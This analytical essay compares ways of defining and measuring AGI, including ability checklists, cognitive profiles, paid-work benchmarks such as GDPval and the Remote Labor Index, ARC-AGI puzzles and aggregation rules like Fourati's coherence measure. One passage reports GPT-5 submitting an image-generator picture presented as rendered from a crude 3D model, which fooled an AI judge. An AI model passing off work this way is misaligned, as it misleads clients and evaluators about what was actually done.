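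To test long-term memory storage, the tester might give the system a 3,000-word story, a phone number or a list of 10 to 20 words, then ask about it in a new session after what the paper calls "48 hours' worth of experiences", with internet search and other outside tools switched off. The system has to recall at least 90 percent of the word list. Many well-educated adults would probably fail to recall 18 of 20 words two days later. The paper concedes that a score of 100 describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, which is a higher standard than its definition suggests.

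Some rules also make the score jump. A system that masters one of the five perception tasks gets 2 points, and it gets no more until it masters all five. The 2 points for visual reasoning require more than 80 percent on each of five benchmarks, one of which consists of reading clocks. A system that could rotate shapes and interpret charts perfectly would get none of these points if it could not read clocks. A system gets the 4 points for avoiding invented facts only if it gives false answers to fewer than 5 percent of a set of short factual questions.

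Many of the tasks, including the school exams and the questions on popular culture, also assume an English-speaking, American upbringing. A well-educated adult could lose points because they went to school in Korea. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures. They also accept that different graders may give the same system different totals, and leave readers to decide whose grading is reasonable.

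### Ten faculties and no total

Burnell and colleagues draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. These methods can distinguish between abilities that all healthy adults share. Some people with amnesia, for example, can learn a skill by practising it but cannot learn new facts, which is a reason to treat the two kinds of learning as distinct.

Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech, movements or computer actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning, resisting a habitual response and switching between tasks. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite, because each requires several basic faculties at once. To mend a bicycle, for example, someone has to see what is wrong, remember how brakes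 work, plan the repair and carry it out. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

Burnell and colleagues want several tests for each of the ten faculties, in different formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. The tests should be private, so that a system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party should check the tests and the results. Testers would then publish a cognitive profile showing where the system stands among people on each faculty and how uncertain each position is. Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten results into a total.

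The three profiles in the paper are hypothetical. One falls below the human median on some faculties, one is above the median on all ten, and one beats everybody in the sample on all ten. Making a real profile requires tests that mostly didn't exist when the paper came out in March 2026, especially for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues therefore launched a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, with $200,000 in prizes for tests of these four faculties and of executive functions.

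*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of the prize-winners, describes a test of executive functions called Turn Bench. In its farm games, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, described this as a critical mistake, and carried on building. In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. All five human testers found the battle games easy, but some leading AI models struggled. This suggests that the games are easy for humans, but a sample of five is far too small to place a model at a percentile of human performance.

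nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, won one of the four grand prizes. It also repeats complaints from an online forum that another winning entry was AI-generated. The piece promotes competing software and offers no other evidence, so both the result and the complaints need confirmation. In any case, the competition asked only for tests, which would still have to be run on a system to produce a profile of it.

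### Where the two lists disagree

| Subject | In the score out of 100 | In the ten-faculty profile |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 10 points | part of memory |
| Mathematics | 10 points | divided between reasoning and problem solving |
| Memory | 30 points, for working memory, storage and retrieval | one faculty, with working memory under executive functions |
| Sight and hearing | 20 points | one faculty, perception |
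| Making images | up to 2 of the points for sight | left out, as an ability that people lack |
| Learning | no heading; mostly part of memory storage | a faculty |
| Attention | no heading; some working-memory tasks require it | a faculty |
| Metacognition | no heading; the nearest thing is avoiding invented facts | a faculty |
| Social cognition | 2 points for working out what others believe, and parts of other tasks | a composite faculty |
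| Speed | 10 points | outside the ten faculties |

These differences can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose one system matches people at everything but takes a minute to give each reply. Its score drops by at least 10 points, but its profile stays the same. Another system works quickly and well alone but cannot cooperate or negotiate. It has an obvious gap in its profile but loses hardly any points.

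Burnell and colleagues leave speed out because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want testers to measure it, since a self-driving car, for example, has to notice a hazard in time to brake. On social skills, Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their tests already include them, with facial expressions under vision and empathy under common sense. But those tests mostly check whether a system understands people, and negotiation also requires interacting with them.

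Burnell and colleagues count deception and persuasion among the skills of the social faculty, while noting that both could be harmful. A system trained never to deceive anyone may do worse on this faculty than a system without such training. Testers would need some way to distinguish a system that cannot deceive from one that can but does not, and Burnell and colleagues treat a system's tendencies separately from its abilities.

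Psychology therefore narrows the choice of tasks but doesn't settle it. Both lists have a basis in research, so someone still has to decide whether general intelligence includes speed or social skill.

### Do abilities go together in machines?

A psychologist can learn a lot about a person in an hour because human abilities are correlated. Somebody who can do calculus can almost certainly remember tomorrow what they talked about today. That inference fails for machines, since GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that tests of on-the-spot reasoning, which predict well how people do on other cognitive tests, may not do the same for AI, and they treat Raven's puzzles only as a test of induction.

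The framework's main protection is to test many narrow abilities directly instead of inferring them from a few, which makes it less likely to miss a large gap. But this doesn't justify sorting the abilities into the same ten groups for AI, since the groups come from correlations between people. GPT-5's scores already vary widely within some groups. Under retrieval, it earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency, which includes tasks such as listing uses for a pencil, but none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts. Its 4 out of 10 for retrieval therefore combines two abilities that may have little to do with each other. Under auditory processing, it got full marks for transcribing speech and none for speech sounds, rhythm or music. Researchers could check whether the groups fit AI by running a factor analysis on the scores of many models.

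The grouping of abilities matters because it determines their weights. Hendrycks and colleagues give every broad ability 10 points because they do not know which abilities matter most in an AI system. But they divide memory into three headings, so it counts three times as much as any other ability. If one leaves out speed, as Burnell and colleagues do, and combines the three memory headings into one, seven equally weighted headings remain. GPT-5's score then rises from 57 to about 70 percent, while GPT-4's rises only from 27 to about 29.

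The weights within each heading are debatable too. Planning, which includes working out a trip to three cities under constraints, is worth 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one of many reasonable possibilities. Adding the scores is also only one way to combine them. They warn that a system could score 90 while remembering nothing, and recommend publishing its results on all ten abilities beside the total.

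Burnell and colleagues don't calculate a total score, so they don't need weights for the ten faculties, but they do need weights within each one. Learning, for instance, includes learning a language, learning by watching others and learning from rewards. They mention simply combining the results, or using a statistical model to estimate each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Neither method determines how many language tasks the test should include.

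### Does a test for people measure the same thing in a model?

An adult who cannot count the letters in "raspberry" probably has trouble reading. A language model does not process letters as a reader does, because software first converts its text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. The model can therefore misspell a word that it uses correctly. The same wrong answer can thus have different causes in a person and a model, although this example has little effect on the score in *A Definition of AGI*, which gives only 1 point for letters.

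A right answer can also be misleading. People find it hard to repeat a long string of digits because they can hold only a few items in mind at once. A language model that receives the digits as text still has them available when it answers, like a person reading them off a card. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, which may show only that the test measures a human limit they do not share.

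Hendrycks and colleagues use the Stroop test to measure how fast a system names things. People take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour, because they cannot help reading it. They require this extra time to be under 90 milliseconds. A system that took ten seconds to name every colour, whether or not the word matched it, would have an extra time of zero and meet the requirement.

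The two groups disagree most clearly about memory. Many systems make up for a lack of long-term storage by keeping a very large amount of text in view or by searching a file of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and insist on testing memory in a new session. They argue that keeping everything in view is expensive and will not scale to work that takes days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues regard the division between short-term and long-term memory as a feature of human brains that may not apply to machines. They would measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever method it uses.

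The second approach better fits the principle of grading what a system can do rather than how. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the workarounds break down over weeks, a test that lasts for weeks will show them failing. If a system passes, there is little reason to mark it down for lacking a humanlike memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept some differences between people and machines. They give points for making images, which a model does directly and a person usually does with a pencil, because they consider turning an idea into a picture an important part of general intelligence today. To guard against memorised answers, they tell testers to reword questions or use similar new ones.

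zxsimon raises a further difficulty. A model's score depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on its ability, so a single set of instructions cannot give a clean measurement. Their suggestion is to run each test with a range of prompts and report the spread of results. They also doubt that "cognitive ability" is the right term for what a language model has, although its behaviour would count as cognitive in a person.

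Employers can partly trust tests of human ability because decades of research link the scores to success at work. According to zxsimon, little such research exists for language models, and Turn Bench does not provide it. Burnell and colleagues also call for this research. They recommend cognitive tests for explaining why a system fails, and consider it "absolutely critical" to test the system on the work it will do.

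## Should the tasks come from paid work or unfamiliar problems instead?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". This definition takes its tasks from the economy, so it needs no theory of the mind to choose them, and a system is general if it can do most of what people pay for. Morris and colleagues see economic value as a potential yardstick but note that it may miss abilities such as emotional intelligence. GDP, for example, includes a childminder's paid work calming a frightened toddler but excludes the same care from a parent.

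François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, instead defines generality as the ability to learn whatever new task comes up, so he tests systems on problems they have never seen. Other researchers list a few very hard and varied feats. The same system can seem close to AGI or far from it, depending on the approach.

### Two samples of paid work

OpenAI built its own sample of paid work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP, then picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. An occupation counted as mainly digital if a language model classed at least 60 percent of its tasks as digital, with important and frequent tasks counting for more. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

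Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. To score a system, other professionals in the same occupation compare its work with a human expert's without being told which is which. They choose the better one or call a tie. They do this for 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five from each occupation.

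In the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6 percent of its comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent by February 2026. Newer results come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version in which models compete with each other for an Elo rating, as chess players do. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points and Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1857, a gap well within the margin of error. These comparisons include no human work, so the ratings don't show how either model would do against professionals.

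GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 percent is closer to an average percentile among professionals than to the share of these jobs it could do, because each comparison is with one professional's work. A system that beat every professional on 60 tasks out of 100 and lost to every professional on the other 40 would score 60 percent. A system at the 60th percentile on all 100 would get the same score, but only the second system would at least match the median professional on every task. The professionals were also unusually good, since OpenAI required at least four years' experience and a record of recognition and promotion.

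The Remote Labor Index (RLI), by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, takes its tasks from past jobs instead of creating new ones. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) started from the 64 categories of work on the freelancing website Upwork. They dropped categories that involve physical work, take time to show results, or produce work that a reviewer cannot easily inspect in a web browser. They paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work, including the client's instructions and the finished product. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240. One is a 3D model of earbuds with five animations. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

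Three evaluators compare the system's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but agreement this high is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each rejected 97 out of 100 projects at random would agree 94 percent of the time. The agreement rate will become more informative as systems start to pass.

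At the launch in October 2025, the best system, the agent Manus, passed 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results as 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) dates the update to July 2026 but gives 16.1 percent for Fable 5.

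Some of this increase comes from giving the systems more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The systems tested in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run.

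### Why do the two give such different pictures?

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | professionals wrote them for 44 occupations | mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical product | reports, spreadsheets, emails | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What the judges decide | which work is better, or a tie | whether a client would accept the work as at least as good |
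| Top score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The gap is just as wide for a single model. GPT-5.2 scored 71 percent on GDPval at a very high effort setting, but 2.5 percent at medium effort on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. The difference in effort is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

Brand and Burnham give two reasons: RLI projects take people longer, and AI is generally worse with images, sound and video than with text. The later results cast doubt on the first reason. Within the RLI, systems did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and perhaps did slightly better. They could finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes but failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. The type of work therefore seems to matter more than its length, although comparing projects within one set cannot establish what causes a gap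 between two sets.

The work a test includes depends partly on what is easy to mark. The RLI leaves out back-end software development, the unseen code behind a website, because reviewers cannot easily judge it in their browser. AI does this kind of work comparatively well. GDPval leaves out tasks that require private data, proprietary software or conversations with other people, which AI probably does badly. A third test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, uses work with verifiable results from 55 sub-industries. Its top pass rate is 45.9 percent.

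None of these percentages is the share of paid work that AI can do. To estimate that share, testers would have to sample the whole economy and decide how to weight the sample. Manus passed 2.5 percent of the RLI projects, but these were cheaper than average and made up only 1.2 percent of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). GDPval picks occupations by their total wages but then gives them equal weight, however many people work in each.

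Marking is another obstacle, because a large sample requires many expert judges. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI judge, which it adjusted until the judge passed older models at the same rate as human evaluators did. The AI judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom and a crude 3D model that was supposed to be its source, but it had made the picture with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this. The AI judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it could track progress, but a framework with fixed cut-offs needs the actual pass rate.

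The definition also has a problem that better sampling cannot solve. When machines do a task cheaply, its price tends to fall, and it makes up less of the economically valuable work. For example, nobody today would include the human computers who once did sums for a living in a sample of occupations. If that keeps happening, the remaining valuable work will increasingly be what machines cannot do, and a system could automate one job after another without ever doing "most" of the valuable work.

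### Unfamiliar problems

Mazeika and colleagues point out that the calculator could not do the jobs that human computers moved on to. They argue that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably be able to learn new jobs too, provided that it had not simply been fitted to the test. Chollet doubts that a test of existing skills can show this. In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", he argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Suppose two people get the same mark in a French exam, one after three months of evening classes and the other after ten years in Lyon. The first is probably much better at learning languages. Chollet would measure intelligence by how efficiently someone turns experience into new skills, taking into account what they knew at the start.

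An employer who needs tax returns done may reasonably not care how the system learned to do them. Morris and colleagues' principle of grading capabilities rather than processes supports this view. But learning is itself a capability, and nobody can train a system in advance for every job it might be given, so Chollet's argument matters for any framework that claims to measure generality.

His first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only things that Chollet expects everyone to know, such as that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical. The current version, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys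 or click on a square. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the aim. There are 135 games, and only 25 are public.

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and it could be included only if at least two of them completed every level. To set the human baseline for a level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by number of moves and uses the count of a player near the middle, such as the third of five. To score a system on the level, it divides the baseline by the system's number of moves and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 gets 25 percent and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and credit for beating the baseline is capped.

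Under these rules, the foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means only that at least two people in ten solved each game. No single person has to have solved them all. The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed. If five people out of ten finish a level, a system that matches the third-best has done better than seven of the ten. A score of 100 percent is therefore well above the median of the people tested, even though the games are supposed to be easy for humans.

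Counting moves is meant to stop systems from succeeding by trial and error, which was possible in a preview of the games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learns nothing and explores systematically, keeping a map of the positions it has reached. It typically solved 30 of the preview's 52 levels, far more than the leading language models of the time. But the score leaves out the computing between moves and the training beforehand, so it measures only part of the efficiency that Chollet defined.

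### How quickly did systems solve each version?

The first version lasted about five years. In 2020 the winner of a public competition solved about 20 percent of its private puzzles, and in 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5 percent. Around the end of that year, OpenAI's o3 made a breakthrough by reasoning at length before it answered. ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about 300 seconds instead of 30. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24 percent, but commercial models were improving quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 percent. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness.

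OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement uses the higher score to claim that the model "saturates" the test. ARC Prize cautions that saturating it would not prove that a system is AGI, partly because the problems do not stay unfamiliar. Once the format is public, developers can generate large numbers of similar puzzles and train on them. ARC Prize believes that this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the numbers that stand for colours in ARC puzzles, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. Keeping the test puzzles private can stop models from memorising the answers, but it does not stop developers from training them on similar puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games deliberately different from the public ones. It also wants to discount scores from systems specially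 prepared for the test, but outsiders cannot easily check what a developer has trained on.

### Short lists of hard feats

A simpler approach is to agree on a few achievements that would convince most people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote such a list for a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

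- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it without making anything up
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions
- learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
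- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from instructions in ordinary language
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

According to AGI Society, eight successes out of ten would count as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Only seven of the tasks can be passed without prize-winning work, so at least one of the eight successes would have to be a book, a screenplay or a discovery of a quality that very few people ever achieve, and practically everyone would fail this test of general intelligence. The list is also less varied than it looks, since six of the tasks involve understanding or writing stories, biographies or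 legal arguments, and none involves working with other people.

The main advantage of the ten-task list is that two people who disagree about AI wrote it down in advance. That makes it harder for either of them to change the standard later, although they could still argue about what counts as Pulitzer quality. Morris and colleagues conclude that failing some of the five tasks on an earlier list by Marcus may show that a system isn't AGI, but that passing all five might not show that it is. The same applies to the ten tasks. Developers can also prepare for published tasks, as Chollet warns.

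### Every environment a computer could generate

Shane Legg, who later co-wrote "Levels of AGI", and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks at all. Their 2007 measure covers every environment that a computer program could generate, where an environment is anything that responds to a system's actions and gives it rewards. The system's intelligence is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by a weight and added up:

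Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is an environment, and V is the system's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Mastering the 10-bit environment would therefore add more to a system's score than mastering a thousand 20-bit ones.

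Nobody can calculate this score directly. There are infinitely many environments, and no general method can find K. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually produce something or run forever. The weights also depend on the programming language. If an environment's shortest program is 10 bits longer in one language than in another, its weight is 1,024 times smaller in the first language.

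Testers can approximate the measure by sampling environments. AGI Society lists a test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that generates interactive environments by a set procedure and can be used with systems of different speeds and abilities. But testers still have to choose the procedure, which amounts to choosing the tasks. The measure also has no human reference group, and it would give negligible weight to anything as complicated as an office. It is more useful as a precise statement of what "general" could mean than as a basis for levels.

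### Physical and compulsory tasks

The charter refers to economically valuable work, which includes plumbing and nursing. GDPval and the RLI leave out physical work. Marcus's earlier list included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, but the list he wrote with Brundage has no physical tasks. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI didn't mean to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. They count physical skills as a bonus, but accept that a system might need a body to learn some cognitive tasks.

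Leaving out physical work is reasonable if the name of the level makes that clear. A system could reach the top of GDPval without being able to do any job on its list in full, since up to 40 percent of an occupation's tasks can be non-digital. Testers could publish a separate grade for physical work, which would also keep poor robotics from lowering the grade of a system that reasons very well.

The case for making some mental abilities compulsory is stronger, particularly for learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, which Morris and colleagues already treat as prerequisites for generality. To know when to ask for help, a system has to predict how well it will do. A system that cannot do this may do 95 jobs well and confidently get the other five wrong, and its user won't know which five to check.

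ARC-AGI-3 tests learning, at least within a single game, but none of these benchmarks tests whether a system knows when to ask for help. GDPval and the RLI supply all the necessary information at the start and do not let the system question the client. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when they received less context, so this is a weakness of the test. Testers could adapt the existing tasks by removing an essential fact, such as the client's budget, from half of them. To pass, a system would have to ask for the missing fact in those tasks rather than guess, and complete the others without asking unnecessary questions.

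### Who may add tasks, and what happens to the old ones?

The "living" benchmark that Morris and colleagues want needs a rule for accepting new tasks. Usually, whoever owns a test decides what goes in it. OpenAI, for example, wrote GDPval and also sells some of the systems tested on it. A developer benefits from tasks that its models do well, and someone who has bet against AGI benefits from tasks that they fail. It would be fairer to let anyone propose a task and have an independent panel decide whether to accept it under a published rule. The rule should require evidence that people can do the task. ARC Prize sets the minimum at two people in ten, but a level that represents the median adult should require at least half to succeed.

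Replacing solved tasks creates a bigger problem. ARC Prize aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives "easy for humans, hard for AI" as a guideline for choosing puzzles. A new version therefore tends to start with low scores, however capable the systems are. Suppose a system passes 90 of 100 tasks, and testers replace those 90 with 90 others that it fails. Its score drops from 90 percent to zero. If they instead add the 90 new tasks and keep the old ones, its score drops to 90 out of 190, or 47 percent. Either way, the system loses any level that requires "most tasks", although it hasn't changed.

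Even small revisions can make scores hard to compare. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the reference point of its GDPval ratings to make them more stable as new models arrive, so ratings from before and after the change can't be compared directly.

A framework could avoid much of this by keeping two lists. Testers would draw the main list by a fixed rule, for example by asking professionals in the same occupations for new tasks each year, without checking whether AI can do them. Before retiring the old tasks, they would give both sets to the same people and the same systems to see whether the new set is harder. The second list would contain failures that testers found by looking for them. These would not count towards the percentage, but a system that failed at something most people can do would not get its level until its developer had fixed the problem or the panel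 had judged it too peculiar to matter.

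## What share of the tasks must a system pass?

Once testers have a set of tasks, they need an aggregation rule to turn the results into one score or level. "Levels of AGI" counts the tasks on which a system reaches a given performance, but Morris and colleagues describe how many it must pass in several ways. When they present the levels, they ask for the minimum performance on "most" tasks. When they discuss testing, they would accept a system that passes "the majority" of a benchmark. They then expect the share to be "a very high percentage", though probably short of 100, and mention 90 percent only as an example of the kind of rule they hesitate to set. They also write that testers can show a system is not AGI at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

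A system can meet one of these rules and fail another. If it passes 150 tasks out of 200, it has a majority but misses 90 percent. Whether it has passed "most" is less clear, since someone who has read most of a book may have read 60 percent of it or 95. If people can typically do even one of the 50 tasks it failed, it might not qualify for the level. Morris and colleagues do not require 100 percent because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent.

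### One profile, five results

*A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 ten scores that show how much the rule matters. As percentages of the available marks, they are 100, 100, 90, 70, 60, 40, 40, 40, 30 and 0, and the zero is for storing long-term memories.

| Rule | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|
| Average of the ten abilities | 57 |
| Abilities with a score of at least 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Abilities with a score of at least 50 | 5 of 10 |
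| Abilities with a score of at least 90 | 3 of 10 |
| Weakest ability | 0 |

With a pass mark of 40, GPT-5 passes eight out of ten abilities, the share that Marcus and Brundage require for their list of feats, but with a pass mark of 50 it falls one ability short of a majority. These scores are shares of marks, not percentiles, so they do not place GPT-5 on the DeepMind grid, but the choice of pass mark would affect the result in the same way if they were percentiles.

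The rules differ in how much they let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. An average allows a lot of this, so GPT-5's score of 100 in mathematics offsets its 0 in memory storage. A count of passes allows less, because a system gets no extra credit for passing by a wide margin, but a pass in one ability still makes up for a failure in another. A rule based on the weakest ability allows none.

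### When does one task become five?

The count also depends on how testers divide abilities into tasks. *A Definition of AGI* divides mathematics into five parts, and GPT-5 gets full marks on all of them. If testers count those parts as separate tasks and leave the other nine abilities whole, GPT-5 scores at least 50 on 9 of 14 tasks, a majority of 64 percent. If they instead split only memory storage, into its three parts, GPT-5 scores at least 50 on 5 of 12 tasks, or 42 percent.

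Counting every part separately is not neutral either. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) lists GPT-5's results on all 47 parts of the ten abilities. GPT-5 scores at least 50 on 28 of them (60 percent) and at least 90 on 21 (45 percent). When the same results are grouped into the ten whole abilities, those shares fall to 50 and 30 percent. The parts are also unevenly distributed, since ten are speed tests and only two concern retrieving memories.

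Fixed weights solve part of the problem. GPT-5's average stays at 57 whether mathematics is one ability worth 10 points or five parts worth 2 points each. A framework that counts passes could also give each ability a fixed share of the total and count passes separately within each one. Testers could then add a hundred algebra problems without changing how much any other ability counts. They would still have to defend how they grouped the abilities, such as the choice in *A Definition of AGI* to give memory three of its ten headings.

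### Fourati's coherence measure

Fourati objects to averages because mental abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs long-term storage. Similarly, the weakest component of a complex machine can limit the whole, as when a car has an excellent engine but is unsafe to drive because it has no brakes.

The objection does not apply to the threshold in *A Definition of AGI*, because a system counts as AGI only if it gets full marks on everything, for a score of 100. Scores below 100 are easy to misread, because a reader may take a 57 to mean that a system is 57 percent of the way to AGI.

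Fourati replaces the average with a family of averages called generalized means. For *n* abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

The number *p* controls how much a high score on one ability can compensate for a low score on another. For a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50, at p = 1. At p = 0, where the formula is replaced by the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores, the result is the geometric mean, 30. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, 18. A driver who covers half the distance at 90 km/h and half at 10 km/h also averages 18 km/h, because the slow half takes most of the time. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lower score, 10.

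Choosing a single value of *p* would be arbitrary, so Fourati calculates the mean for every value from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

Coherence = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, for p from −1 to 1

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The 58 comes from an earlier version of GPT-5's scores, which now average 57. On this measure, GPT-5 still scores more than three times as high as GPT-4, but it is about a quarter of the way to 100 rather than more than half.

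The measure's weak point is how it handles zeros. A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati avoids this by raising any score below one in a million to that floor. Raising the floor to one in a hundred increases the geometric mean of GPT-5's current scores from about 15 percent to about 39 percent, and the coherence score from about 23 to 36. The paper gives scores from 0 to 100, but reproducing these results requires converting them to fractions between 0 and 1. Without that conversion, the one-in-a-million floor would be a hundred times lower in effect, and the geometric mean would fall to about 10 percent.

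Fourati suggests treating the floor as the smallest competence that a test can detect. This is sensible, but it does not support a floor of one in a million. By the same 3/*n* rule of thumb used for samples of people, a system that fails all of 300 questions could still have a success rate as high as 1 percent. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million questions. For a test of ordinary length, one in a hundred is closer to what testers can detect, so 36 is a more defensible score for GPT-5 than 24.

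The floor also makes the first point above zero raise the coherence score far more than later points do. If GPT-5 earned 1 point out of 10 for memory storage, its average would rise from 57 to 58, but its coherence score, with Fourati's floor, would rise from about 23 to 48. Two more points would bring it only to about 54. Fourati simulates this three-point improvement and takes the large increase as a sign that fixing the weakest ability does the most for coherence. That may be true of real systems, but the simulation isn't evidence for it, because the formula guarantees the result.

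Zeros become more common as testers divide abilities more finely. GPT-5's 70 for reasoning falls to 5 under the unweighted geometric mean of its five parts, because the model scored 0 on adapting to changed rules, which is worth 1 point out of 10. Fourati concludes that the published ability scores are inflated. An equally good explanation is that the geometric mean is too sensitive to how an ability is divided, since almost any ability has some small part that a system cannot do at all.

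### Does coherence match other tests?

Fourati argues that coherence gives a truer picture than the average because coherence scores are close to results on two hard benchmarks. GPT-5's coherence score is 24, and on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles its Pro version scored about 18 percent and the version Fourati calls "High" scored 10 percent. GPT-4's coherence score is 7, and it scored 6 percent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning questions.

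This comparison uses two models, each with a different benchmark, and its result depends on the floor. With a floor of one in a hundred, GPT-5's coherence score is twice the Pro version's result on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's rises to about 12, twice its result on the other benchmark. There is also no obvious reason for a percentage of puzzles solved to equal a percentage of coherence.

Fourati's appendix contains a counterexample. Fourati applies the measure there to 17 published benchmark results for four other models. Gemini 3 Pro gets a coherence score of 67 percent but scores 31.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2, one of the 17 benchmarks. With no zeros among its 17 scores, its coherence score is close to their ordinary average of about 72 percent. The change may come from using these benchmarks instead of the ten abilities, but then the earlier agreement also depended partly on the choice of tasks.

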